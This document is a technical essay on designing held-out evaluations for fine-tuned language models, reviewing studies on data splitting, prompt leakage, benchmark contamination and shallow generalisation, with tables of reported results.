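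Generators often produce similar texts that have no common source, and records of where each text came from cannot reveal these similarities. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes asking a model for five exam questions in each of 200 separate conversations. The first 30 batches were varied, but 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found similar repetition in fiction, with a lighthouse in half of 20,000 generated stories. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found that they relied too heavily on a small set of stock words, introductory phrases and rhymes.

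A fixed list of subjects stops the generator from returning to otters, but it doesn't control the rest of the text. Bedtime stories about an otter and a heron may both feature a lighthouse. This is harmless if lighthouses are equally common in stories about kettles. If they appear mostly in stories about animals, the model could learn to end lighthouse stories with a question, and would then appear to apply the rule to herons. Short test prompts don't remove the cue, because the model may add a lighthouse to its own story before the ending. The evaluator can look for such details by comparing word counts between the trigger and control examples in the training data.

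Separate runs reduce overlap more when their instructions differ. *PersonaForge* (2026) built its 138 test prompts and 6,333 candidate training records in independent pipelines. Three searches for matching text found nothing, and a similarity check led the researchers to remove two training records. The exam questions, which all came from one repeated prompt, overlapped far more, although the two papers measured similarity in different ways.

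### How wide a family should be

Some fields have a ready-made definition of a family. Several patent documents can cover a single invention, and *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) removed from its training data every document whose patent family also appeared in the validation or test data. Biologists can measure how much of one sequence matches another. *Refnd* (2026), a tool for dividing such data, shows that close relatives in the training data can raise test scores. Under a random division, the predictions of a simple model and a more complex one had correlations of 0.60 and 0.66 with the true values. The correlations were 0.63 and 0.73 on test sequences at least 80% identical to a training sequence, but 0.45 and 0.50 on those at most 50% identical to any. When the tool kept similar sequences together, both models scored about 0.51, so the complex model no longer had an advantage.

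There is no agreed measure of this kind for prompts. The evaluator has to decide which similarities would let a model succeed without learning the rule, and recent studies have drawn the line at very different levels.

The narrowest unit of division is the immediate source from which questions are generated. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by calling software tools. They first collected 2,587 traces, which are records of successful tool calls, and then had a generator write three questions for each. They split the traces using a fixed seed, balanced them by complexity, and kept all three questions from a trace on the same side of the split. The traces came from 676 abstract templates, about four per template, and the paper describes no rule for keeping traces from the same template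 together. A model may therefore have been trained on the same plan it was tested on, with different tools, so the test measures performance on new traces but not necessarily on new kinds of workflow.

Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, divided their data by whole categories. Their three tasks were a guessing game with 17 categories of hidden object, price negotiations over 13 brands of car, and online shopping with 37 product categories. They listed the categories, then assigned 60% at random to training, using a single seed. They then generated synthetic conversations, each of which began with the first two steps of a real conversation from a training category.

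Even these categories can separate similar objects. In the guessing game, a pen is classed as an office supply and a marker as art, while a blender is classed as electronics and a whisk as a kitchen tool. If one category is used for training and the other for testing, the test category is new to the model, but some of its objects are similar to those in the training data.

A more serious weakness is that the validation data came from the same held-out categories as the test data. Verma and colleagues' method uses these validation conversations both to weight the training examples and to update the fine-tuned model directly, while the ordinary fine-tuning it is compared with never used them. In one low-data version of the guessing game, the new method scored 3.46 and ordinary fine-tuning with synthetic data scored 1.01. The fairer comparison is with another method that had access to the same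 validation data and scored 2.80.

In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate uncertain quantities, such as an athlete's strength given a few match results. They divided the scenarios by a more abstract feature, the motif, or pattern in the evidence, such as a player who wins consistently but loses once. Changing only the names or wording would have kept the pattern the same, so a model could have reused a memorised scenario template. The fine-tuned models made the smallest errors on new questions about training scenarios, but they also clearly beat the original model on new motifs and on healthcare, a domain that one of them had not been trained on.

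The broadest way to divide task frames is to hold out whole tasks. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others whose tasks and prompt templates were all new. Sadrieh also checked the templates by reading them and removed any that changed one task into another. One of these turned HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, into topic classification, so the model would have been tested on a training task with new data. A separate validation set kept the training tasks and templates and held out only examples, so the thesis can report generalisation to new examples alongside the harder generalisation to new tasks.

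An evaluator of the question-ending rule could follow these designs by holding out every bird, or every frame that asks for a story or poem. If a model passes such a test, that is stronger evidence that it generalizes than if it passes a test on herons after training on egrets. But dividing by category leaves fewer independent units. With 17 categories and 60% in training, only about seven remain for the test, and one unusual category among them can shift the result considerably.

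### Leakage through the generator's instructions

A careful division can still fail if the person who instructs the generator uses the test to do so. This happens most directly when the generator's input includes a test prompt. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) generated training answers from one part of HealthBench, a collection of medical prompts, and tested on another. The two parts came as separate files, yet 586 of the 1,000 test prompts were also among the 3,671 prompts intended for training. The researchers removed these duplicates before generating any answers, leaving 3,085 training prompts.

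Worked examples are easier to overlook because they appear in the instructions, not in the datasets. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) kept its worked examples out of the training, validation and test data. It also paraphrased the training examples only after the data was split, and left the test prompts unchanged.

An instruction to avoid herons has a similar flaw, because it gives the generator a held-out name, and the generator may write about egrets instead. Supplying only the permitted names and searching the output for held-out ones is better. The run that generates test prompts can receive a list of training prompts to avoid repeating, but the run that generates training prompts should never receive test prompts.

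The generator's instructions can also put the rule's condition into the text. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, half of the real patent documents mentioned the name of a category they might belong to, compared with 79% to 91% of the synthetic ones. The paper found that this did not by itself explain which categories gained from synthetic data. In a behavioural experiment, however, if the instructions refer to "this living thing", the phrase may recur in the training prompts and become the cue the model learns. This risk is worth avoiding, and the generator needs only the subject's name and the required ending, so the instructions can leave out the category.

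A general description of the test is the hardest leak to notice. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured the effect of such a description on activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that followed the user's instruction. Four generators wrote the training conversations under two prompts. The general prompt defined the concept and gave one example. The detailed prompt added a numbered list of the kinds of conversation in the evaluation, one for each dataset, and assigned one kind to each request.

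The scores below are for 590 training samples, averaged over the four generators. They give the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the probe detects | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Range of change across generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.88 | 0.93 | +0.03 to +0.11 |
| Harmful replies | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.03 to +0.03 |
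| Replies that follow the instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | +0.03 to +0.18 |

Checkervarty found no exact or near-duplicate overlap between the generated conversations and the evaluation data, so a check of the finished text would have passed all of these training sets. Still, three of the four generators gained at least 0.14 on instruction following.

Part of that gain may come from conversation length. The general prompt asked for two short messages, while the detailed one allowed longer conversations, and two of the six evaluation datasets for instruction following consist of longer conversations. In another experiment, which isolates the effect better, Checkervarty removed from the training data all samples written for one kind of conversation and then scored the probe on that kind. The probe typically kept 95% of its improvement for high-stakes situations and 90% for harmful replies, but only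 67% for instruction following. Describing the test in advance therefore matters most, and a held-out test is most informative, where learning one kind of conversation helps little with the others.

Checkervarty rightly treats the detailed prompt as a legitimate method for developers who can describe the conversations their probe will monitor. But they shouldn't use the resulting score to support claims about kinds of conversation they didn't describe. It is unknown how much a detailed prompt would change a fine-tuned model's score, since probes learn from a frozen model and need far fewer examples. In either case, though, the prompt can reveal held-out task frames to the generator. For example, a researcher who tells the generator to include "some reference-style formats, as in the evaluation" has told it about the held-out dictionary entries without naming them.

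### What the division costs

Holding out a share a of the subjects and a share b of the frames leaves (1 − a)(1 − b) of the items for training and ab for the strictest test. With a third of each held out, 320 of the 720 items (44%) are left for training and 80 (11%) for the strictest test. The other 320 cannot be used for training, but they help with diagnosis, as in the four-group table.

The generator can easily make up the lost volume by writing several versions of each of the 320 items, but this doesn't restore the variety of the missing frames. If a rule carries over poorly from one kind of request to another, as instruction following did for the probes, a model trained on eight frames may do worse than one trained on all 12. The test would then slightly underestimate how well the developer's model could have done with all 12 frames.

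Adding subjects only partly makes up for having just four test frames. Sadrieh found that the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular example accounted, on average, for 54% of the variation in an example's score, and that one template was rarely the best or worst for every example. Adding subjects averages out the effects of these combinations. If a frame is hard for every subject, however, the only remedy is to add frames that make different requests, not new wordings of the same four.

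The held-out subjects may be harder than the training subjects. Suppose the model takes six of the 30 living things, such as coral and lichen, for non-living. On average, two of them will be among the ten held out, but about 8% of random divisions will hold out four or more. With four held out, a model that applies the rule perfectly to its own classifications would score 60% on the held-out living things and 90% on the 20 in training. This 30-point gap looks like memorisation. To prevent it, the evaluator can ask the original model, before fine-tuning, whether each subject is alive, then drop the misclassified subjects or spread them evenly across the training and held-out sets.

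### Rotating the division

Another remedy is to repeat the experiment with different subjects held out. The evaluator divides the subjects into three groups of 20 and the frames into three groups of four, then fine-tunes three models, each with a different group of subjects and of frames held out, so that every subject and every frame is held out once. The strictest test grows from 80 items to 240. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the margin around a rate near 50% shrinks from about 15 points to nine, ignoring variation between frames and between the three models. Nine models, one for each pairing of the groups, would cover all 720 items.

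Some researchers use several random divisions instead of a planned rotation. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025), a study of distinguishing human research ideas from generated ones, kept all paraphrases of an idea on the same side of each division and averaged its results over three random divisions. *Refnd* averaged over ten. If each of three random divisions held out a third of the subjects, about 30% of the subjects would never be tested, so planned rotation makes better use of a small list.

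Repeating the training on one division does not show how much the results depend on which items were held out for testing. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* ran each model with three training seeds on a single fixed division, and notes that the resulting intervals are too narrow. They leave out an uncertainty of about six percentage points from the choice of 218 test items.

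Rotation requires fine-tuning several times, which is practical for small models but may not be for large ones. It also measures how well a training recipe works on average, so a developer who needs to know whether a specific model has learned the rule still has to test that model on subjects held out from its training.

### Invented subjects

A subject held out of fine-tuning has usually still appeared in pretraining. Pretraining may have included thousands of children's books about otters and herons, many with questions in them, and hardly any about staplers. Invented subjects avoid these associations, as Berko's made-up words did. For example, an evaluator might tell the model that a "dremmel" is a small wading bird that nests in reeds, then ask it to explain to a child what a dremmel is.

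The model needs the description to classify a dremmel as alive or not, but adding one changes the layout of the item. A model trained on bare names may make errors because the layout is unfamiliar, so some of the training items should describe their subjects in the same way. An item about a dremmel then tests whether the model can work out the category from a description and apply the rule, while an item about a real heron tests whether it can do so from what it has already learned. These abilities may differ, so the two rates should be reported in separate columns.

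Subjects invented by a language model are also less independent than they appear. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) had a Claude model create 120 fictional people, of whom 119 were usable, and held some of them out. In a check for answers shared between different people, 15 of 240 cases overlapped, mostly because details such as coeliac disease and the name "Blue Note" recurred. Each combination of question and answer was still unique, so the overlap did little harm. For the running example, a simple program could build the names from random syllables, and the evaluator could write the descriptions from a planned list of habitats, materials and uses. The names should go to living things and objects at random, so that their sound doesn't reveal the category.

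## Experiments that train on some items and test on the rest

Dividing subjects and frames in advance prevents an error. Researchers can measure how large that error would have been by training a model on some items and comparing its scores on those with its scores on items it did not see. Some experiments change only the wording of the trained questions, some hold out half the items of a test, and a few hold out whole kinds of instruction.

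### Trained questions in new words

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) taught new facts to five commercial models, all now superseded, through OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services. Some facts came from news reports that appeared after the models' training data ended. Others described 25 invented people with random names, each with a weight, a home town and four other attributes. Two more datasets replaced old knowledge with revised medical guidelines and renamed functions in a programming library. After training the models for up to 30 passes through the questions and answers, Wu and colleagues asked them the same questions, along with altered versions. The table gives the percentage correct for the three OpenAI models.

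| Facts | Test question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | as trained | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News | reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| News | moved to a future date | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Invented people | as trained | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Invented people | reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| Medical guidelines | as trained | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| Medical guidelines | turned into a patient's case | 54 | 36 | 30 |
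| Renamed functions | as trained | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Renamed functions | turned into a coding task | 18 | 6 | 6 |

For the invented people, new wording alone lowered GPT-4o's score by 72 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by only 11. The drop varies so much between models that an evaluator cannot subtract a standard correction from a score on trained items. Part of the drop on the news questions may have another cause, because Wu and colleagues also changed the prompt's general instructions and layout.

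The questions about future dates work like control items. One trained question asks for the temperature at the first pitch in Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024, and the answer is 103 degrees. When the year is changed to a future one, the model should decline to answer, but the three models got at most 10% of these questions right. GPT-4o's learning was therefore too narrow, because it often missed a trained fact when the wording changed, and also too broad, because it rarely declined when a small change had made the question unanswerable.

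Google's two Gemini models correctly answered no more than 6% of the news and people questions they were trained on. The training had not worked, so their scores of 0 to 2% on the reworded versions are not evidence about generalisation.

Wu and colleagues also asked questions that follow from a trained fact, such as whether a person weighs over 150 pounds. After fine-tuning, scores on these questions went from 38% to 45% for GPT-4o mini, from 57% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 63% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 150 questions about 25 people, changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

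The training data had to include all 25 people, because Falekefud Rabajevu's weight can't be inferred from facts about the others. To hold out individuals, a researcher has to supply the facts in some other form. For example, the training data could contain written descriptions of all 25 people, but questions and answers about only 15 of them. Questions about the other ten would then test whether the model had learned to answer from descriptions in general.

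### A whole test copied into pretraining

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text containing zero to 3,162 added copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to about ten copies scored close to those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to their maximum.

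The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them, keeping the other the same. With either change, every model they report on scored 0.04% or less, however many copies it had been trained on. The gains therefore came from memorised solutions. However, these models were too small to do competition mathematics at all, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model with some real ability might respond differently to the same copies.

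Memorised solutions were also sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. To reproduce a stored solution, a model has to choose the memorised token at every step. If it does so with probability 0.99 each time, it completes a 15-token solution 86% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

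In the trained models this probability changed along the way. For most of them, the negative log-probability of the t-th token was approximately

E + A·t^(−α)

where E, A and α depend on the model's size and the number of copies. Adding these terms over a whole solution gives the negative log-probability of reproducing it. If E is above zero, the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the sum approaches a limit, and the model can reproduce even very long solutions. *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks*, an abstract from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, reports the same effects of temperature and length. It appears to describe an earlier stage of the same work, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

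Raising the temperature would be a poor way to detect memorised behaviour in the running example, because the stored-ending model has memorised only the kind of ending that goes with each subject and has no long text to reproduce.

Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the separate training problems that come with MATH. This improved the models' predictions on the test problems when pretraining had included fewer than ten copies of the test, and made them worse when it had included more than ten. But on problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning improved the predictions in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily contaminated models were learning something general while forgetting the memorized solutions. A developer who checked only the original test would have concluded that fine-tuning had made these models worse.

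### Half of each benchmark in training

A reworded test item is still the same item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on some items of a test affects its performance on the others. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned a model on material from one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items of both halves.

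- MuSR consists of long murder mysteries with two suspects. The experiment used 250 of them.
- MBPP consists of short programming tasks in Python, with about 210 in each half.
- ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who owns what.

The training material was either exact copies of the seen items or semantic duplicates, which word the same underlying problem differently, so a model that can solve one can solve the other. For MuSR, the researchers had new stories written from the logic trees that a program had used to generate the originals. They left the tree unchanged, changed one branch that did not affect the solution, or changed all the branches about the innocent suspect. For MBPP, a language model reworded the tasks and wrote different solutions. The ZebraLogic duplicates combined paraphrasing, shuffled clues and substituted categories, such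 as shapes in place of colours.

The experiments tested Olmo 3 Instruct, which has seven billion parameters and published training data. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote out the reasoning for the training answers. Each benchmark also had a control, a different test from a related field: TrueDetective for the mysteries, HumanEval for the programming tasks and ARC-Challenge for the puzzles. Another comparison used the existing training texts that most closely resembled the benchmark items without duplicating them. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

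| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | new story, same tree | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | one branch changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| | all innocent branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| MBPP | nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
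| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| ZebraLogic | nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | shuffled and substituted | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| | shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| | all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |

Training on exact copies of half the MBPP tasks raised the score on that half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4. An evaluator who tested only on the copied tasks would have reported 63%. Holding out items was enough to expose this error, because the model scored 49% on the held-out tasks, close to its starting score.

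On MuSR, comparing the trained and held-out halves did not reveal the contamination. Training on exact copies of one half's items raised scores on both halves by more than 21 points, so an evaluator with a clean set of held-out mysteries would have reported 87% and might have concluded that the model had become much better at reasoning. The score on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning a gain that extends to held-out items of the same benchmark but not to related tests.

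The unseen mysteries are new subjects in a familiar frame. One program generated all the stories, and their trees have the same kinds of branches, for means, motive, opportunity and suspicious facts. A model that has learned how these stories work can use that knowledge on any of them. The experiment does not show that this is what the model learned, but it would explain why it mattered so little which stories were in the training data.

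"Contamination" is an awkward word for this result, because the copied mysteries did not duplicate any in the unseen half. They gave the model practice on other examples of the same task. The similar texts do not help to separate practice from duplication here, because Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing like a MuSR problem among them. The quality of the written reasoning also mattered. In shorter runs on exact copies, the model reached 87.1% with reasoning from Opus 4.5, which itself scored 91.6%, and 82.5% with reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 84.0%.

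Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks had a broader effect. It raised scores by 8.7 points on the seen half, 7.2 on the unseen half and 11.7 on HumanEval. The largest gain was on HumanEval, a separate test, so the generalisation was not shallow. The alternative solutions had an explanatory comment above every line of code, which may have taught the model something about programming that the original solutions did not.

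On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies helped the seen half five points more than the unseen half, but the standard error of that difference could be as large as three points. Most of the altered versions had almost no effect, while all three changes together lowered scores on both halves by nearly nine points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combination made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles.

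### How much weight the controls can bear

The claim that the MuSR gains are shallow depends on the flat score on TrueDetective. Random guessing on that test gives about 24%, and Olmo 3 scored 28% before any fine-tuning. If the puzzles are far too hard for the model, it could get noticeably better at solving mysteries and still fail them. Each TrueDetective score also has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the difference between two scores is uncertain by about nine points either way. ARC-Challenge is also a weak control, because it consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles.

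Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and treat the flat controls as only weak evidence against transfer. They recommend choosing a control that comes from the same field and on which the model already scores well above chance.

Before the experiment, Olmo 3 had trained on exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic items, and its training data contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP task. Many of the "unseen" items were therefore not new to the model, which could have narrowed the gap between the halves. The researchers' search of the training data found no sign of this problem for MuSR.

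### The same experiment at lower doses

A developer would rarely fine-tune almost entirely on benchmark items, so in a second experiment Spiesberger and colleagues mixed the mysteries into ordinary fine-tuning data. They estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate the content of any given MBPP task, and applied this rate to MuSR. The clean run used 10,000 ordinary examples. The other runs replaced 500 of these with four semantic duplicates, or four exact copies, of each of 125 seen mysteries. The table shows the percentage correct after ten passes through the data.

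| Model | Half | Before | Clean run | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Guessing between two suspects gives 50% accuracy, so all three models started at or near chance. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points over the clean run in every model. The two halves stayed within three to seven points of each other, and in Qwen3 they had already differed by four points before training.

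In the second experiment, exact copies produced gaps of 24 to 34 points on the same benchmark where they had produced none in the first. Whether an item-level hold-out detects the error therefore depends on the training as well as the test. The first experiment started from a model that already followed instructions and trained it on mysteries for at most six passes. The second started from models that had only been pretrained and trained them on each copied mystery 40 times, mixed in with thousands of unrelated examples. Comparing the two experiments cannot show which of these differences mattered.

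Holding out items removes only part of the error in Qwen3.5's score. The model scored 100% on the copied mysteries and 75% on the unseen ones, so the hold-out removes 25 points. The 75% is still almost 12 points above the clean run's score, because the model had been trained on other mysteries of the same kind.

The result for Olmo 3 is the least secure. After five passes, the run with semantic duplicates was no better on unseen items than the clean run (56.5% against 57.4%). Over the next five passes, its score rose to 62.4%, while the clean run's fell to 51.0%. More than half of the final 11-point difference comes from the clean run's decline. The statistical tests also treat the questions as the sample, so they do not account for chance differences between training runs.

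The rate of four in 10,000 is realistic for short Python tasks, which are common in training data, but the search found no natural duplicates for MuSR. The experiment therefore shows what would happen to a benchmark like MuSR if its content were as widespread as MBPP's, not what has happened to MuSR scores so far.

### Could developers train on everything?

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may no longer need models that generalise far beyond their training, because they can bring every common task into the training data. If users mostly ask for familiar tasks, a model with shallow generalisation will serve them well, and the usefulness of current models suggests that this approach works.

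The researchers accept that this is a valid aim, but they argue that a developer who adopts it should say so, because test scores conventionally depend on keeping training and test data strictly separate. They also argue that even perfect interpolation between known cases may not be equivalent in practice to handling new ones.

The strength of the objection depends on whether anyone can list the cases in advance. The developer of the shop's assistant can train it on all 40 products, but a rule such as "do not help anyone gain unauthorised access" has to hold in situations that nobody has listed. A high score on familiar kinds of request does not show whether a model follows such a rule in the unfamiliar cases, which matter most. The reply about disclosure holds for both the assistant and the rule, because a reader cannot tell from a score of 87% which aim the developer had.

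Experiments with new instructions show that training on a wider range of material can improve a model's performance on material outside the training data.

### Holding out the instruction itself

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied constraints that users attach to a request and that a short program can check, such as answering only with yes or no. The usual test, IFEval, has 25 templates for such constraints, and many models score above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained too heavily on those templates. They built IFBench, whose 300 prompts combine 58 new constraints with real user requests that had never appeared in public.

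Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the difference between IFEval and IFBench scores as overfitting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar constraints. They also deliberately chose difficult constraints, such as a ratio of two statements to every question, which a model might fail even if it had never seen IFEval.

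The IFBench training experiments are more informative because they compare scores before and after training. The researchers wrote 29 more constraints for training, added those from IFEval, and rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model whenever a program confirmed that it had followed them. The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The 19-point gain on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data, shows that the model generalised, though it still failed more than half of the new prompts.

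The choice of test constraints also affected a comparison between training methods. Pyatkin and colleagues compared this reward-based training with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, using the same starting model and prompts for both. The reward-based method led by ten points (89.7% to 79.7%) on IFEval, whose constraints were in the training data. On IFBench, whose constraints were new, it led by only 1.3 points (30.6% to 29.3%), a small difference given that each score, based on 300 prompts, has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

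Holding out the numbers inside a constraint gave a smaller version of the same test. In one run, the training prompts set upper limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts set upper limits of 1 to 20. The model consistently did worse than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked as well as training on exactly those values, and often better. For a behavioural rule that contains a number, such as "keep the answer under N words", an evaluator can hold out a range of values as well as subjects and frames.

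Holding out the whole category of length or keyword constraints from training lowered the IFEval score the most, whereas holding out the letter case or format category hardly changed it.

The training also had unwanted effects on other abilities. The same model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, a model was asked to solve a shop's pricing problem and include certain words in its answer. It repeated those words over and over and never solved the problem. The IFBench score cannot show this damage because it only measures whether the answer obeys the constraint.

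### Wrong rules that fit most new items

A model can also succeed on new items with a rule that is slightly wrong. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models objects such as a "medium blue rectangle", each labelled true or false according to a hidden rule, and asked them to label the next set. The models learned from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, but their scores are hard to interpret for the same reason.

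Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only simple combinations of colour, shape and size. In one experiment, GPT-4 also had to state the rule it was using. For these 34 rules, it labelled 93.4% of the last quarter of the objects correctly, about as well as people did, but the last rule it stated was equivalent to the true rule for only 15 of the 34. The stated rules agreed with its own labels 96.3% of the time, which suggests that it often used a faulty rule that still gave mostly correct labels.

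For example, one rule accepted every object except non-blue circles. GPT-4 gave the rule as "rectangle or triangle", which was wrong only for blue circles and fitted 93% of the labels.

Held-out subjects can also hide a wrong rule. Suppose a model is trained to end answers about living things with a question, but learns to do so only for animals. If eight of the ten held-out living things are animals, it scores 80% on trigger items with new subjects, which looks like the right rule with occasional lapses. The evaluator can find the cause by reporting the rate for plants separately, provided that the battery contains enough of them, which a random choice of subjects does not guarantee. It helps to write down the likely wrong rules before generating the battery and to include subjects for which those rules and the right one predict different answers.

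### From accuracy to behavioural rules

The sizes of these gaps do not carry over directly to behavioural rules. A new mathematics problem can be too hard for a model, but any competent model can end a paragraph with a question. If a model fine-tuned to do this fails to do it for herons, it either has not learned the rule or has not recognised that the rule applies. Behavioural rules may therefore generalise more easily than the skills in these experiments, with a smaller gap between seen and unseen items. The same ease makes a habit more likely to spread to prompts where it does not belong. Accuracy tests rarely measure this spread, because every item has a right answer. The questions about future dates in *FineTuneBench* are an exception, and models did badly on them.

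The designs of these experiments are more applicable to other studies than their numerical results. A researcher can measure the effect of training on particular subjects by randomly assigning subjects to the seen and unseen halves, scoring both halves before training, and adding a control run trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The control run matters because ordinary data alone raised Qwen3's score on unseen mysteries by almost eight points.

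A behavioural battery also needs something like a control benchmark. Held-out frames, such as dictionary entries, partly serve this purpose, but they come from the same list of short, tidy requests as the training frames. A stricter control would use ordinary conversations in which a heron comes up in the third message or in the middle of a request for travel advice. If the rule expression rate is 95% on new subjects in the battery and 20% in those conversations, the model has learned to follow the rule mainly when answering short, tidy requests.

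Choosing such a control is easier for a behaviour than for a reasoning skill. The model can produce the response, so a low rate cannot mean that the test was too hard, as a low score on TrueDetective might. The evaluator must still check that the rule covers the test conversations. "An answer about a living thing" clearly covers a request to explain herons, but it is debatable whether it covers a travel plan that mentions them. If the training data never settled that question, a low rate there may reflect an unclear rule rather than a failure to generalise.

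## How the score changes when the same data are divided differently

Researchers can also measure the effect of familiar material without building new training sets, by dividing the same data in two ways and comparing the same method's scores. When the test set already exists and they cannot repeat the training, they can at least sort the test items by their overlap with the training data.

### Single questions or whole people

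In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) divided one dataset both ways while developing a detector for wrong answers. For each question in the dataset, ScientistQA, a language model chooses which of two scientists fits a short description, and the detector predicts from the model's behaviour or internal activity whether the answer is correct. ScientistQA contains several questions about each scientist, so the scientists are the subjects and the questions are the items.

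The scores are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking measure used earlier for the activation probes, and guessing gives 0.5. If the detector gives two correct answers 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2, it ranks the correct answer higher in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so its AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.904 means that the detector ranks the correct answer higher in about 90% of such pairs, not that it is right 90% of the time.

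The perturbation detector blanks out phrases in the question and records how the model's preference between the two names shifts. The hidden-state detector is a small neural network that takes the activity in one of the model's middle layers as input. "Known" marks questions where a separate check confirmed that the model had the relevant facts.

| Model | Questions | Perturbation, people held out | Perturbation, random questions | Hidden-state, people held out | Hidden-state, random questions |
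|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | known | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| | all | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral | known | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| | all | 0.739 | 0.789 | 0.585 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | known | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| | all | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.565 | 0.783 |

Dividing the data randomly by question, rather than holding people out, raises the perturbation detector's score by one to five points and the hidden-state detector's by 14 to 22. The perturbation detector leads by at least 14 points in every row when people are held out, but when the data are divided by question, the two are nearly level in most rows, and the hidden-state detector leads in two of them.

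A likely reason is that the hidden states identify the person a question is about. If Llama usually answers questions about a certain chemist correctly, a detector trained on some of those questions can label the answers to the rest as correct without learning how errors arise. The perturbation detector also uses hidden states, but it compresses them to 80 numbers and passes those to a simple linear classifier. The audit cannot show whether the perturbations or this simpler design protected it from this problem.

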